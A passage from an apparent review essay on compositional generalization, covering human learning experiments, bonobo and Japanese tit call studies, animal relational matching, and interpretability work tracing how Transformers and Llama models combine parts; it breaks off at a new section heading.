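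However, people do much worse under some conditions. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, asked participants to move a cartoon pirate to the right place on a screen after seeing a coloured shape. In one version, colour determined the position along one axis of a grid and shape determined the position along the other. Five colours and five shapes made 25 combinations. Without being told the rule, participants received feedback on nine combinations and then had to find the places for the other 16.

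The nine training combinations filled one row and one column of the grid. When participants saw all of the row and then all of the column, or the reverse, 47 out of 58 generalised to the new combinations. When they saw the same nine in random order, only 36 out of 60 did. (These figures leave out people who had not learned the training combinations well enough.)

The choice of examples made an even larger difference. In another experiment, Dekker and colleagues trained some people on a row and a column and others on the two diagonals of the grid. About three quarters of the first group generalised, but only about a third of the second did. The diagonals include every colour and every shape, so both groups had enough information to work out all 25 places. If researchers had used only the diagonals, they might have concluded that most people can't combine a colour with a shape.

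Ordinary networks showed the opposite pattern. None of the 63 trained on a row and a column generalised, compared with 24 of the 61 trained on the diagonals. Dekker and colleagues then added a second set of connections that switches the first set on and off, and the networks benefited from the same kinds of training that helped people.

The order of examples also matters for rules that people build up in stages. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, participants had to learn a two-part rule in which one feature of an object multiplied a quantity and another reduced it. Participants who could learn one part before encountering the whole rule later gave the predicted answer for 44.7% of new cases, compared with 22.6% for those who had the stages in the opposite order.

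A good model of people should benefit from the same teaching as they do, but these effects may not be enough to identify the mechanism. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans*, reproduced the effect of order on the grid task without any extra connections. Their Transformer had practised on related tasks and then learned the new grid from examples in its input, with its weights frozen. It generalised to new combinations and did better when the examples came in blocks. A network without this practice, which had to learn the grid by changing its weights, did better with a random order but generalised poorly.

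Two older language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, also generalised well from nine examples and benefited from blocks, without being trained for the task. At least two quite different designs can therefore produce the human pattern. In the specially trained Transformer, the advantage of blocks depended on what it had practised, so the same advantage in people might also come from experience rather than from how the brain is built.

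Nobody knows how much practice of this kind people have had. The adults in Lake and Baroni's experiment were new to the invented language, but they had spent decades learning words and using them in new sentences. Irie and Lake suggest that children may get better at combining concepts partly through such practice. They note that preschool children seem able to work out the combined effect of two visual changes, while infants do not. Learning could explain this difference, but so could brain maturation. A network that learned to generalise from a child's experience would make the learning explanation more plausible, but Irie and Lake knew of no successful meta-learning model trained on experience of that kind and amount.

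## Evidence from animal calls and animal experiments

Researchers cannot explain a test to a wild animal, and its past experience is even harder to trace than an adult volunteer's. They can record an animal's calls and note the circumstances, play calls to it and watch how it reacts, or train it on a task with pictures. Most research on calls concerns pairs of calls. The Japanese tit, a small forest bird, has one call that warns of danger and another that attracts other tits. It gives the warning call followed by the attracting call when gathering others to harass a predator. The meaning of such a pair might come from its two parts, or the pair might be a third signal that merely sounds like the other two run together.

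### Trivial and nontrivial composition

The University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* uses the phrases "blond dancer" and "bad dancer" to illustrate trivial and nontrivial composition. In trivial composition both meanings hold, so combining them amounts to "and". A blond dancer is blond and is a dancer. In nontrivial composition, one part modifies the other. A bad dancer may be a good person, because "bad" describes only the dancing.

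Trivial composition is weak evidence for a rule of combination because, as Klinedinst (2025) explains in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, the two signals would convey the same thing if given separately. If someone shouts "Fire!" and then "Over here!", listeners can put the two together without any grammar. A nontrivial combination would be harder to explain this way, which is why a report of three in wild bonobos attracted so much attention.

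### Inferring meaning from context

For *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025), Mélissa Berthet recorded bonobos in a reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo and filled in a 336-item checklist for every call, according to Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times. The items included whether a tree had just fallen and whether the caller was grooming a friend. The analysis used 735 observations of 30 bonobos, according to Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) in *Structure without semantics*. It covered seven types of single call and 19 types of pair, with two calls counting as a pair if the second came within two seconds of the first.

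Berthet and colleagues inferred the calls' meanings with a method from linguistics, which assumes that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. They used a statistical technique to convert the checklists into positions on a five-dimensional map, where calls made in similar circumstances lay close together. They used the average position of all the whistles to represent the whistle's meaning. Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* reports that Berthet roughly translates the whistle as "let's stay together" and a softer call, the peep, as "I would like to ..."

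The researchers scored the pairs in steps, asking whether a pair's meaning differed from the meanings of its parts, whether it could still derive from them, and whether it differed from their sum. Four pairs passed as compositional, and three of those as nontrivial. *Bonobo communication shares many structural similarities with human language* lists the three as high hoot and low hoot, peep and whistle, and peep-yelp and high hoot. Each of the seven single calls occurred in at least one of the four compositional pairs. Bonobos gave the peep and whistle together in tense social situations, such as dominance displays.

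The computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested to Scientific American that the nontrivial pairs might be idioms, like "break a leg". Berthet and colleagues think this unlikely, because by their calculations the pairs' meanings are still related to those of their parts. But Klinedinst points out that a signal can have this relation to its parts because of its history. If bonobos once often made two calls together because both suited a certain situation, the pair could have become a single signal for that situation, and today's bonobos might learn or inherit it whole.

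This makes it hard to show that a nontrivial pair is compositional. If its use is close to the sum of its parts, the bonobo may just be making two calls. If its use is far from the sum, the pair may be an idiom. The best evidence against both explanations would be a part that makes the same change in several pairs, as "bad" does in "bad dancer" and "bad singer". Klinedinst notes that Berthet and colleagues identify no such general rule. The high hoot occurs in two of the three nontrivial pairs, but it comes first in one and second in the other, so those two pairs do not clearly test a single rule. Steinert-Threlkeld has proposed training a computer on the meanings of the calls and testing whether it can predict the meanings of pairs it was not trained on.

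### Did the bonobo data show anything?

Wartel and colleagues doubt that there is a result to explain. They created 10,000 datasets by replacing every checklist answer with a simulated coin toss, so the calls had no connection with the situations. The original analysis still found at least one significant difference in 34.5% of these datasets. When they also kept the gaps in the original records, the figure rose to 84.3%.

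They compare these rates with the 5% expected from a sound test. That figure applies only if the test corrects for multiple comparisons, since without the correction, twenty independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. Either way, a method that finds patterns in coin tosses this often can't support a claim about meaning by itself.

Wartel and colleagues then found that about 12% of the variation in the checklists lay between call types rather than within them. When they randomly shuffled the call labels and repeated the analysis, 26% of the shuffled datasets showed at least as much separation. They conclude that the study provides no statistically significant evidence of compositionality in bonobos.

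That conclusion seems right, but the reanalysis is not good evidence that bonobo calls lack composition. Its test covers single calls as well as pairs, so it also fails to show that peeps and whistles occur in different situations. Many of the 336 items may be unrelated to the calls' meanings and could hide a real difference. There are also only 5 to 18 observations of each pair.

Even a sound analysis of these recordings would describe only the signals and when bonobos produce them. Berthet and colleagues describe compositionality as a feature of the bonobo "vocal system", and they did not test what listeners understand. The psychologist Klaus Zuberbühler says researchers will eventually need to ask the bonobos themselves whether they agree with the proposed dictionary.

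*Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences* (Clay and Zuberbühler, 2011) reports an earlier experiment that did test listeners. Four captive bonobos learned to find kiwis in one place and apples, which they liked less, in another. They then heard sequences of four calls that a familiar bonobo had made on finding one of the two foods. The listeners used the sequences to work out which food the caller had found, although single calls were a poor guide to the food's quality. However, a listener could do this by tallying the more and less excited calls, without any rule about how one call affects another.

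### Nested patterns in primate calls

Recordings can also show how calls are arranged, whatever the calls mean. In September 2026 a team led by the linguist Remo Nitschke reported that some call sequences of common marmosets, olive colobus monkeys and bonobos fit a supra-regular grammar, a kind long thought to be unique to humans. A device with a fixed amount of memory can follow any regular grammar. It can check, for example, that every hoot in a sequence comes before every grunt. But it can't check that there are as many grunts as hoots in sequences of any length, because the count may exceed its memory. Human sentences such as "the cat the dog chased escaped" also need more than a regular grammar if the nesting has no limit, since each noun must be matched with its own verb.

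The team built one model of each kind and compared how well they predicted what came next in a sequence. *A Comparative Study of Primate Communication Systems* (Nitschke, 2026) says that the researchers first validated the method on artificial and human data. Some of the primate datasets then showed signs of both kinds of grammar. *Primate Communication May Follow Grammar Patterns Once Thought Uniquely Human* (Cockerill, 2026) quotes the team's conclusion that supra-regular grammars "most likely" generate some parts of the sequences, and notes that the datasets were small.

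Recordings can't prove that the monkeys use a nested grammar, because any finite set of recordings also fits a regular grammar, if only one that lists every sequence. Researchers can only show that a nested grammar predicts the calls better or describes them more simply. The grouping might also come from events. If a predator approaches, pauses and leaves, an animal that just reacts to each stage will produce calls in groups. Researchers could test this by provoking calls with a model predator that stays still.

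Nested sequences need not be compositional either. Nitschke and colleagues allow that the groupings may be purely formal, like the structure of music. If so, a group of calls would have no meaning for its parts to determine. The patterns also do not show that listeners use them. *A primate grammar enabling incremental processing* analysed alarm sequences from wild olive colobus monkeys and found that the first calls alone reliably distinguished urgent cases. A listener could therefore learn something important without working out the structure of the rest.

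### Playing calls to Japanese tits

Playback experiments test the listener directly and let researchers create combinations that no animal has produced. In *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls* (2016), Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser first tested 21 wild Japanese tits. The species' alert call has three different notes, A, B and C, and its recruitment call is a string of seven to ten D notes. Each bird heard ABC, D, the natural combination ABC–D, and background noise, for 90 seconds each. A second experiment compared the natural combination with the reverse, D–ABC. The team's next study, *Wild Birds Use an Ordering Rule to Decode Novel Call Sequences* (2017), replaced the D notes with the "tää" recruitment call of another species, the willow tit.

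| Playback | Scanning for danger | Approaching the loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | Yes | Rarely |
| D | Rarely | Yes |
| ABC–D | Yes | Yes |
| D–ABC | Reduced | Rarely |
| ABC–tää | Yes | Yes |
| tää–ABC | Reduced | Rarely |

The birds scanned about as much in response to ABC–D as to ABC alone, and they approached about as often as they did for D alone. How much a bird scanned was also unrelated to whether it approached. This suggests that the D notes don't just make the warning more alarming, since a general increase in arousal should have strengthened scanning and approaching together.

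Arousal is harder to exclude in a similar experiment with chimpanzees, which Zimmer also describes. When they meet a snake, chimpanzees sometimes combine a call of fright or surprise with one that summons others. When researchers played this combination through a loudspeaker, chimpanzees looked towards it for almost a minute, compared with a few seconds for either call alone. That is longer than the two separate responses added together, but two alarming sounds could easily be more than twice as alarming as one. A response different in kind from the responses to the separate calls would be better evidence. Some chimpanzees did leap into a tree, as they often do when snakes are around, but a very frightened chimpanzee might do that whatever had frightened it.

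The tits may instead be responding to two separate calls in succession, scanning because of the first and approaching because of the second. The reversed playback counts against this, since D–ABC contains the same two calls just as close together. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues objected, in *Meaningful syntactic structure in songbird vocalizations?* and elsewhere in the same debate, that a bird in danger has reason to scan before approaching, but not to approach before scanning. Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser (2018), in *Call combinations in birds and the evolution of compositional syntax*, reply that the gap between the calls is too short for a bird to act on one before it hears the other. The tits also keep scanning as they approach, rather than finishing one action before starting the other.

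Suzuki and Matsumoto (2022), in *Experimental evidence for core-Merge in the vocal communication system of a wild passerine*, tested the same explanation with one loudspeaker or two. They set up a stuffed shrike, a bird that preys on tits, and played calls to 64 flocks, 16 for each arrangement. When both calls came from one loudspeaker in the natural order, the tits typically approached the shrike and flicked their wings at it. The tits rarely did so when the order was reversed, or when the calls came from two loudspeakers ten metres apart, even with the same timing.

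Suzuki and Matsumoto conclude that tits have "core-Merge", the capacity to join two items into a single unit. Their critics deny this in *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations*, and the two sides have since argued about whether the critics misunderstood the term. The experiment does show that tits take account of where calls come from. However, Klinedinst describes a proposal by the linguist Philippe Schlenker and colleagues that could explain this even if tits hear the calls as two separate messages. If one bird both warns of danger and calls for company, it most likely wants help with a predator. If one bird warns and another calls for company, they may be responding to different things. The proposal attributes the order of the calls to a general principle rather than a rule of grammar.

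### A new combination

The birds might also have learned ABC–D whole, as a single signal meaning "mob". Suzuki acknowledges in *Animal linguistics* that they would then respond poorly to D–ABC because it is unfamiliar. The experiment with willow tit calls is the most important of the series because it addresses this possibility. Japanese tits flock with willow tits outside the breeding season and approach when they hear "tää", so they treat it roughly as a synonym of D. No tit produces ABC–tää, but the birds responded to it much as they did to ABC–D. The design resembles the substitutivity test for neural networks.

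A bird that had learned ABC–D as a single unit could still pass the test if ABC–tää sounded similar enough. To check this, the researchers shortened "tää" to the length of the Japanese tit's own call, which should have made the two more alike. Tits did not approach the shortened version, so similarity of sound doesn't seem to explain why they approach the full-length one.

Klinedinst is not satisfied with this control. Shortening the call may have made it sound unnatural, and the reported results cover only the shortened call on its own, not the more direct test of playing it after ABC. European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of black-capped chickadees, a North American species they never meet, so some birds apparently recognise such calls without having learned them. Japanese tits might likewise respond to ABC–tää because it shares some feature with mobbing calls in general. Klinedinst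 suggests testing Japanese tits that have never lived alongside willow tits. If these birds ignored ABC–tää, the response of other Japanese tits would depend on having learned what "tää" means, and it would be much harder to argue that they hear the combination as one familiar signal.

If the tits passed this test, Suzuki and colleagues would have good evidence for their claim that listeners process calls compositionally, though only for a single pattern of two calls. Bolhuis and colleagues object that tit calls lack the hierarchy and free productivity of human language. Suzuki and colleagues agree that nobody has shown either in tits, but answer that the definition of compositionality doesn't require them. They are right about the definition, since Evans's toy language is compositional without being productive.

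The experiments don't show systematicity either, because D–ABC seems to mean nothing definite to a tit. Suzuki and colleagues compare it to saying "out watch" instead of "watch out". The birds are sensitive to order, but the reversed call doesn't give them a second message to understand.

Suzuki's work on snake alarms addresses a separate question, whether tits can think about what the calls describe. He reports that tits have a special alarm call for snakes. Tits that heard it approached a stick that an experimenter was pulling along like a snake, but they ignored the stick if they heard other calls or if it moved differently. He takes this to show that the call evokes an image of a snake before the bird has seen one. That would partly meet Camp's requirement that a thinker be able to think about absent things. But the experiment used a single call, so it doesn't show that a tit can recombine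 the parts of a thought.

### Relational matching in the laboratory

Laboratory tasks come closer to testing thought, because the animal doesn't need a communication system. In relational matching, an animal sees a sample pair, such as two red shapes, and must choose which of two other pairs shows the same relation. The choices might be two blue shapes and a pair with one red shape and one blue. The blue pair is correct because its shapes match each other in colour, as the sample's do, even though only the other pair contains red. If the sample were a green shape and a yellow one, the red and blue pair would be correct.

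An animal that succeeds at the task with new colours seems to understand sameness and difference apart from the particular things compared. That understanding would be important to systematic thought, since a mind that can think both aRb and bRa must grasp R in a way that doesn't depend on one arrangement of a and b. Researchers have used results from the task as evidence that some animals have relational concepts and others do not.

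Vegner and colleagues describe work by Mike Young and colleagues showing that certain animals solved it in another way. They responded to entropy, a measure of how varied a display is. If pᵢ is the proportion of items of kind i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two red shapes have an entropy of 0, and so do two blue ones. A red shape and a blue one have an entropy of 1, because each colour makes up half of the pair. An animal that chooses the pair whose entropy is closest to the sample's will therefore be right every time, whatever the colours. It needs only an impression of how mixed each display looks, and doesn't have to compare individual items.

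The shortcut works on colours that the animal has never seen, so success with new items rules out a memorised list but not the shortcut. It resembles the piece-by-piece translation that let networks score well on SCAN. Failure is ambiguous too. Vegner and colleagues note that a distracted or uninterested child may fail a test of something it can do, and the same could be true of a baboon or a pigeon.

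Experimenters can exclude the shortcut without recording from the animal's brain by using displays with equal entropy. Suppose the sample is a row of red, blue, blue, and the choices are green, yellow, yellow and green, green, yellow. Every row has two items of one colour and one of another, so they are equally varied (H is about 0.92), and an animal that attends only to variety would have to guess. An animal that chose correctly with new colours would have to be using the positions of the matching items. It might be comparing the items with each other, or it might have learned to look for a uniform patch on the right. Telling these apart would take another set of displays.

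## Tracing how a network combines parts

Experimenters have to design new displays to check whether a baboon is using a shortcut. With an artificial neural network, they can also record every activation, disable any component and rerun the same input. Researchers have used this access to find out whether networks that handle new combinations do so with reusable parts. Some do, while others use a large collection of partial rules. One network's activations contained the right parts, but it still failed on new combinations of them.

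### Probing, ablation and swapping

Probing is the weakest of the three main methods. Researchers record a network's activations for many inputs, then train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those activations, such as which word is the subject of a sentence. The usual probe is linear, meaning it only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered properties that varied at random and were irrelevant to the network's task.

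Ablation tests whether a component matters by setting its activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and checking what the network can no longer do. But if two components do the same job, disabling only one changes nothing. Almost any damage can also lower a score, so a drop is informative only if disabling similar components lowers the score less.

Activation swapping, also called patching, allows a more specific prediction. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy a component's activations from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the component carries the feature that differs, the network should give a particular new answer that researchers can predict. Random damage would rarely produce that answer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these techniques, treats interventions on activations as the gold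 standard for locating the components behind a behaviour, though they need a lot of computing.

Researchers sometimes claim more than their methods support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims to identify such mismatches. In this hierarchy, a probe supports a claim about correlation, while an ablation or a swap supports a claim about the effect of intervening on the network.

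### Following one example through a small network

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, used versions of all three methods on a network small enough to trace by hand. Its task resembled the disc-and-word task that Lake and Baroni gave people. The network was a Transformer with two layers for reading the prompt and two for writing the answer. It was trained on 10,000 problems, each with its own random meanings for the symbols. With its weights frozen, it then solved 98% of 2,000 new problems. A test problem could reuse individual colour assignments or functions from training, but not the complete set from any training problem.

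A Transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which in this task is a symbol or a colour. Attention moves information between tokens, and each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. From each token's list, a head computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of every available token, number by number, and adds up the products for each key. The higher a token's total, the more of its value the head copies into the updated token's list.

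Suppose the query is (2, 0) and the head can copy from two tokens, with keys (2, 0) and (0, 2). The totals are 4 and 0. The head divides each total by the square root of the length of the lists, here √2, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the two numbers so they add to 1. This gives weights of about 94% and 6%, so the head copies almost entirely from the first token. Researchers say the updated token "attends to" the first token.

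In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the question is "B S A". The prompt also gives the meanings A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and one example of the function S, which is "A S D = pink red". S swaps the symbols on either side of it, so the answer is red, blue. The network gets there in five steps:

1. The A in "A = red" attends to the A in the question and copies its position there, which is third. The B in "B = blue" copies "first" in the same way.
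2. Each colour attends to its symbol and copies that position, so red now carries "third" and blue carries "first".
3. In the example of S, each colour on the right attends to its symbol on the left. Pink comes from D, the third item on the left, so it carries "third". Red comes from A and carries "first".
4. The answer begins with a start marker. The marker attends to the first colour in the example's output, pink, and copies "third".
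5. The marker then attends to the colour whose symbol is third in the question. That is red, so the network writes red.

To produce the next colour, the network repeats the last two steps, starting from the red it has just written. This red attends to the second colour in the example's output and copies "first", which leads the network to write blue.

Pink only shows that S puts the third item first, and it does not appear in the answer. The network therefore applies S as a pattern of positions that any symbols can fill, much like a rule with variables.

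Step 3 needs two heads, one that attends from pink to D and one that attends from pink to S. Tang and colleagues hypothesise that the network compares the two positions to work out where D stands in the example. They tested the rest of the chain more directly.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. One head performed most of step 5, and for each of the first three colours in an answer, the token it weighted most was the correct one more than 90% of the time. They then disabled the heads that feed into it. Disabling both the head responsible for step 1 and another that does a similar job removed the position labels from the output of step 2. Disabling the heads for step 2 disrupted the labels that reach step 5. The two heads in step 3 preserved the labels when all the other heads in the reading layers were disabled, and disabling either of the two disrupted the labels.

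In the most direct test, Tang and colleagues exchanged the positions of A and B in the information that step 1 copies, and left everything else unchanged. If their account is right, blue should now carry "third", and the head in step 5 should attend to blue instead of red. The head did switch to blue, and since only the positions had changed, this is good evidence that it matches colours by position.

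Tang and colleagues predicted how the edit would affect the attention of one important head, but they have less evidence about its effect on the network's final answer. They write that they have not completely changed the output colours with this edit, and they attribute this to other heads that do similar work.

This is still much better evidence of reusable parts than the 98% score, because the same few heads handle whichever symbols and colours appear. However, another description might fit the interventions equally well. Tang and colleagues' program-like summary of the mechanism also covers only simple problems with one function and two symbols, whereas people in the earlier experiment had to apply one operation to the result of another. In addition, a network that relied only on matching positions should be equally accurate for every colour, but the one Goodale and Mascarenhas tested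 was not.

### Separate parts for separate subtasks

In an earlier study, *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for parts without tracing each step. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it. A network could solve the task by checking separately for "inside" and "touching" and then combining the results, or by learning a single template for the whole arrangement.

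Lepori and colleagues froze each trained network and searched for a small set of its weights, a subnetwork, that could judge "inside" by itself. If the network handles the two subtasks separately, this subnetwork should do well when the odd image fails on "inside" and badly when it fails on "touching". Removing the subnetwork should leave a network with the opposite pattern.

The results mostly went in the predicted direction, both for image networks and for a small language model that did similar problems about grammatical agreement, but they were uneven. Networks that had to combine "touching" with the number of shapes seemed to have a compact subnetwork for "touching" and to handle number in a more spread-out way.

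The search could also produce a working subnetwork that the original network never used, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. Lepori and colleagues therefore ran the same search on untrained networks with random weights. All but three of their results differed significantly from those of the random networks, and the result for number was one of the three that did not.

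The remaining results are evidence that networks can develop separate parts without anyone building them in. These results concern an easy kind of combination, since the two subtasks are joined only by "and", as in "blond dancer". Lepori and colleagues also left open whether networks with more separate parts are better at new combinations.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) connect the two more closely. They trained a two-layer Transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where the answer is 36. (Sums wrap round at 59, like hours on a clock, so 50 + 20 is 11.) They withheld about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. They also restricted some variables to one side of the sum. For instance, b appeared only after the plus sign in training, and the network was then tested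 on problems such as b + 14. It got 99.4% of the withheld sums right and 99.6% of the problems with variables in new positions.

The network's attention finds the number assigned to each variable and passes it to a final set of units that adds the numbers. When b is 17, the activations that reach these units are almost the same for b + 19 as for 17 + 19. Exoo and colleagues ran this final set alone on every pair of numbers, and the units got 99.94% of the sums right. So the network uses one module to add both numbers and variables, which explains why a sum it has learned with numbers also works with variables.

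### Structure that a network does not use

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, found a network whose activations gave a misleadingly good impression. Each problem gave the network several pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown numerical function, then asked for the output for one more input. The researchers built every function from the same six modules, using the formula

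W = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z₆θ₆

Each θ (theta) is a module, a full set of weights for a small network. The numbers z₁ to z₆ are the function's code and set how much of each module goes into the mixture W. Training left out certain combinations of modules.

A standard Transformer did reasonably well on functions that used familiar combinations of modules but failed on the withheld combinations. Yet a linear probe trained only on familiar combinations could read the correct code from the network's activations on the withheld ones. The activations encoded which modules were involved, in a form that carried over to new combinations, but the network didn't use this information to calculate the answer. Anyone who had only probed the network might have expected it to succeed.

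Kobayashi and colleagues built a second version that had to use the code. Its Transformer passed its output through a narrow bottleneck to another component, which set the weights of a small network, and only that network calculated the answer. This version handled the withheld combinations but failed completely on functions that were not made from the six modules. The standard Transformer had some success with those functions, which suggests it had learned a rough, general way of fitting functions that did not depend on the modules. The researchers also showed mathematically how a Transformer could carry out the modular solution, but training did not produce it in the standard version.

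*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) tested a bottleneck on a range of tasks and found that it generally made little difference. The bottleneck extracted the right variables, but later stages of the network did not use them well. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2024), however, reports that larger Transformers with more training data did generalise to new combinations. It also identifies a code within attention that predicts which subtasks a network is performing on new combinations, which suggests that the network reuses what it learned in training.

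### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Good performance can also be misleading about mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation swapping to find a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular task. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit in Llama3-8B with averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

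The middle and later layers of the circuit produce the answer, and about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough to do so. Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to particular digits or to two identical numbers. Each unit slightly raises the scores of many answers, and the correct one usually ends up with the highest score. For example, if the 150-to-180 unit were active along with one that raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 and another that did so for numbers from 140 to 160, only 158 would be raised by all three.

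Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test it, they disabled all the units of one type and compared problems that fit the type's pattern with problems that didn't. Accuracy fell more on the problems that fit, by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. The loss was partial because other types still supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes with no units disabled, it had plenty of relevant units, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right.

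This mechanism reuses parts, since each unit contributes to many sums, so it is not a lookup table. But the parts are not digits and no step carries a ten, so it is not the column method that children learn either. Neither a test score nor evidence that arithmetic has a separate component in the network would reveal this. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier findings that disabling such units ruins arithmetic while leaving many other abilities comparatively unaffected. A network can therefore have a separate component for a task even if that component does not follow a single general procedure.

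These models treat each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as one token, so they don't receive the separate digits that the column method needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models which process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Variables in a larger language model

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a more rule-like process in Llama3-70B. The researchers gave the model groups of three arbitrary words in an ABA or ABB pattern, with the last word missing from the final group. After "dog cup dog" and "pen sky pen", the pattern is ABA, so the model should complete "hat oak" with "hat". After "dog cup cup" and "pen sky sky", the pattern is ABB, so the answer is "oak". The model got 95% of such problems right.

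Yang and colleagues describe three stages, each with its own attention heads. Early heads label a word A or B based on which other word in its group it matches. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier groups to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Late heads find the word with the predicted label in the unfinished group and copy it.

The difficulty is to separate a word's role from the word itself. Yang and colleagues did this by swapping activations between prompts such as "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog". The last word is "dog" in both, but it is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If the swapped activations carry only the word, the answer should stay the same. If they carry its role, the answer should move from "hat" towards "oak". The researchers measured the effect as

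s = (oak* − hat*) − (oak − hat)

where each word stands for the score the model gives it, and the asterisk marks scores after the swap. If "hat" leads by 5 before the swap and "oak" leads by 3 afterwards, the effect is 3 − (−5) = 8.

Fairly few heads had the predicted effects. When Yang and colleagues disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, it reached zero only after they had disabled almost all the heads. The swaps used only 20 prompts, but the results of the two kinds of intervention support each other.

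The activations also kept some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues think this could explain why the content of a problem sometimes affects how well language models reason. It could also explain an effect like the one Goodale and Mascarenhas found with colours, but only tracing the network they tested would show whether it does.

Language models also don't always go through the intermediate step when they combine facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examined questions such as when the author of a given book was born. Models sometimes retrieved the author and then the author's birth year, and sometimes went directly from the title to the year. They tended to take the direct route when a simple mapping led from their representation of the title to that of the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026)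 summarises studies in which models retrieved the intermediate fact correctly but their later layers often did not use it, much as in Kobayashi and colleagues' network.

### How the mechanisms arise in training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They also replaced the average activation for one role with the average for the other. The "flip rate" is how often this swap changes the network's answer to the one the other pattern requires.

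In one experiment, they varied how many words always had the same role. At one extreme, every word could be an A or a B, and at the other, half the words were only ever A and half were only ever B. All the networks were nearly perfect on new problems of the kind they had trained on, but the flip rate fell from 98% at the first extreme to nearly zero at the second. Equal scores therefore concealed different mechanisms. (A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one, since a network might represent the role somewhere that the swap doesn't reach.)

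A better behavioural test could also detect a difference. When Li and Webb reversed the words' usual roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if every word had appeared in only one role during training.

More varied training made the role-based mechanism more likely. With only two patterns, the flip rate was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100 words and close to 100% for 500 or more. With 100 words and ten patterns, it was 95%. Networks with small vocabularies could also solve the problems in some other way at first, with their flip rate rising sharply only when training continued well after their accuracy had levelled off.

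The network's design mattered less. Even a plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as much training as a Transformer to reach its highest accuracy. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded an explanation of why systematic minds are the norm. For these networks, at least part of the explanation is their training data, because varied examples make it harder to succeed by learning facts about individual words.

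Parts can also develop one at a time. Exoo and colleagues' network learned to add plain numbers first. Its accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between training steps 5,300 and 5,400, as attention began to find the numbers assigned to the variables. It did not learn to handle b in the position missing from training until around step 15,000. In a second run, the late difficulty involved a different variable, so the order of the stages seems more stable than the details.

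*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) also reports three phases, in networks that learned sequences with nested structure. Layers became more specialised early in training, then levelled off, and success on new combinations came last. Liu suggests that this success may require specialisation, but the study includes no interventions. In one of the two types of network, average specialisation fell slightly while performance on new combinations was improving. Liu attributes the fall to the work becoming concentrated in one layer.

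### From small networks to frontier models

One clear case is enough to show that a network without built-in symbols can learn to reuse parts, and Exoo and colleagues provide one in a small network. But studying small networks can't show that a larger network uses the same mechanism, even for the same task. Li and Webb's networks developed something like the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B, but not the other two. Instead, they applied the pattern to new words by gradually transforming the activations at the end of the prompt.

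The methods are also hard to scale up. Tang and colleagues traced a few dozen attention heads largely by hand, but Llama3-70B has thousands, and they expect larger models to require more automated methods. Llama3-70B dates from 2024 and is well behind the frontier models of late 2026. Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they do some of the combining in text, which anyone with access can read. A circuit for one-step answers would therefore explain only part of what they do.

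A failure found in one network may not occur in another either. Kobayashi and colleagues' network did not use its own code, but *Attention as a Hypernetwork* suggests that more data and larger networks can change this. To find out how a particular frontier model combines parts, researchers would need to run ablations and swaps on that model. If its weights are not public, only the developer and people it gives access to can do this.

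## Why inspecting the mechanism may not settle the matter

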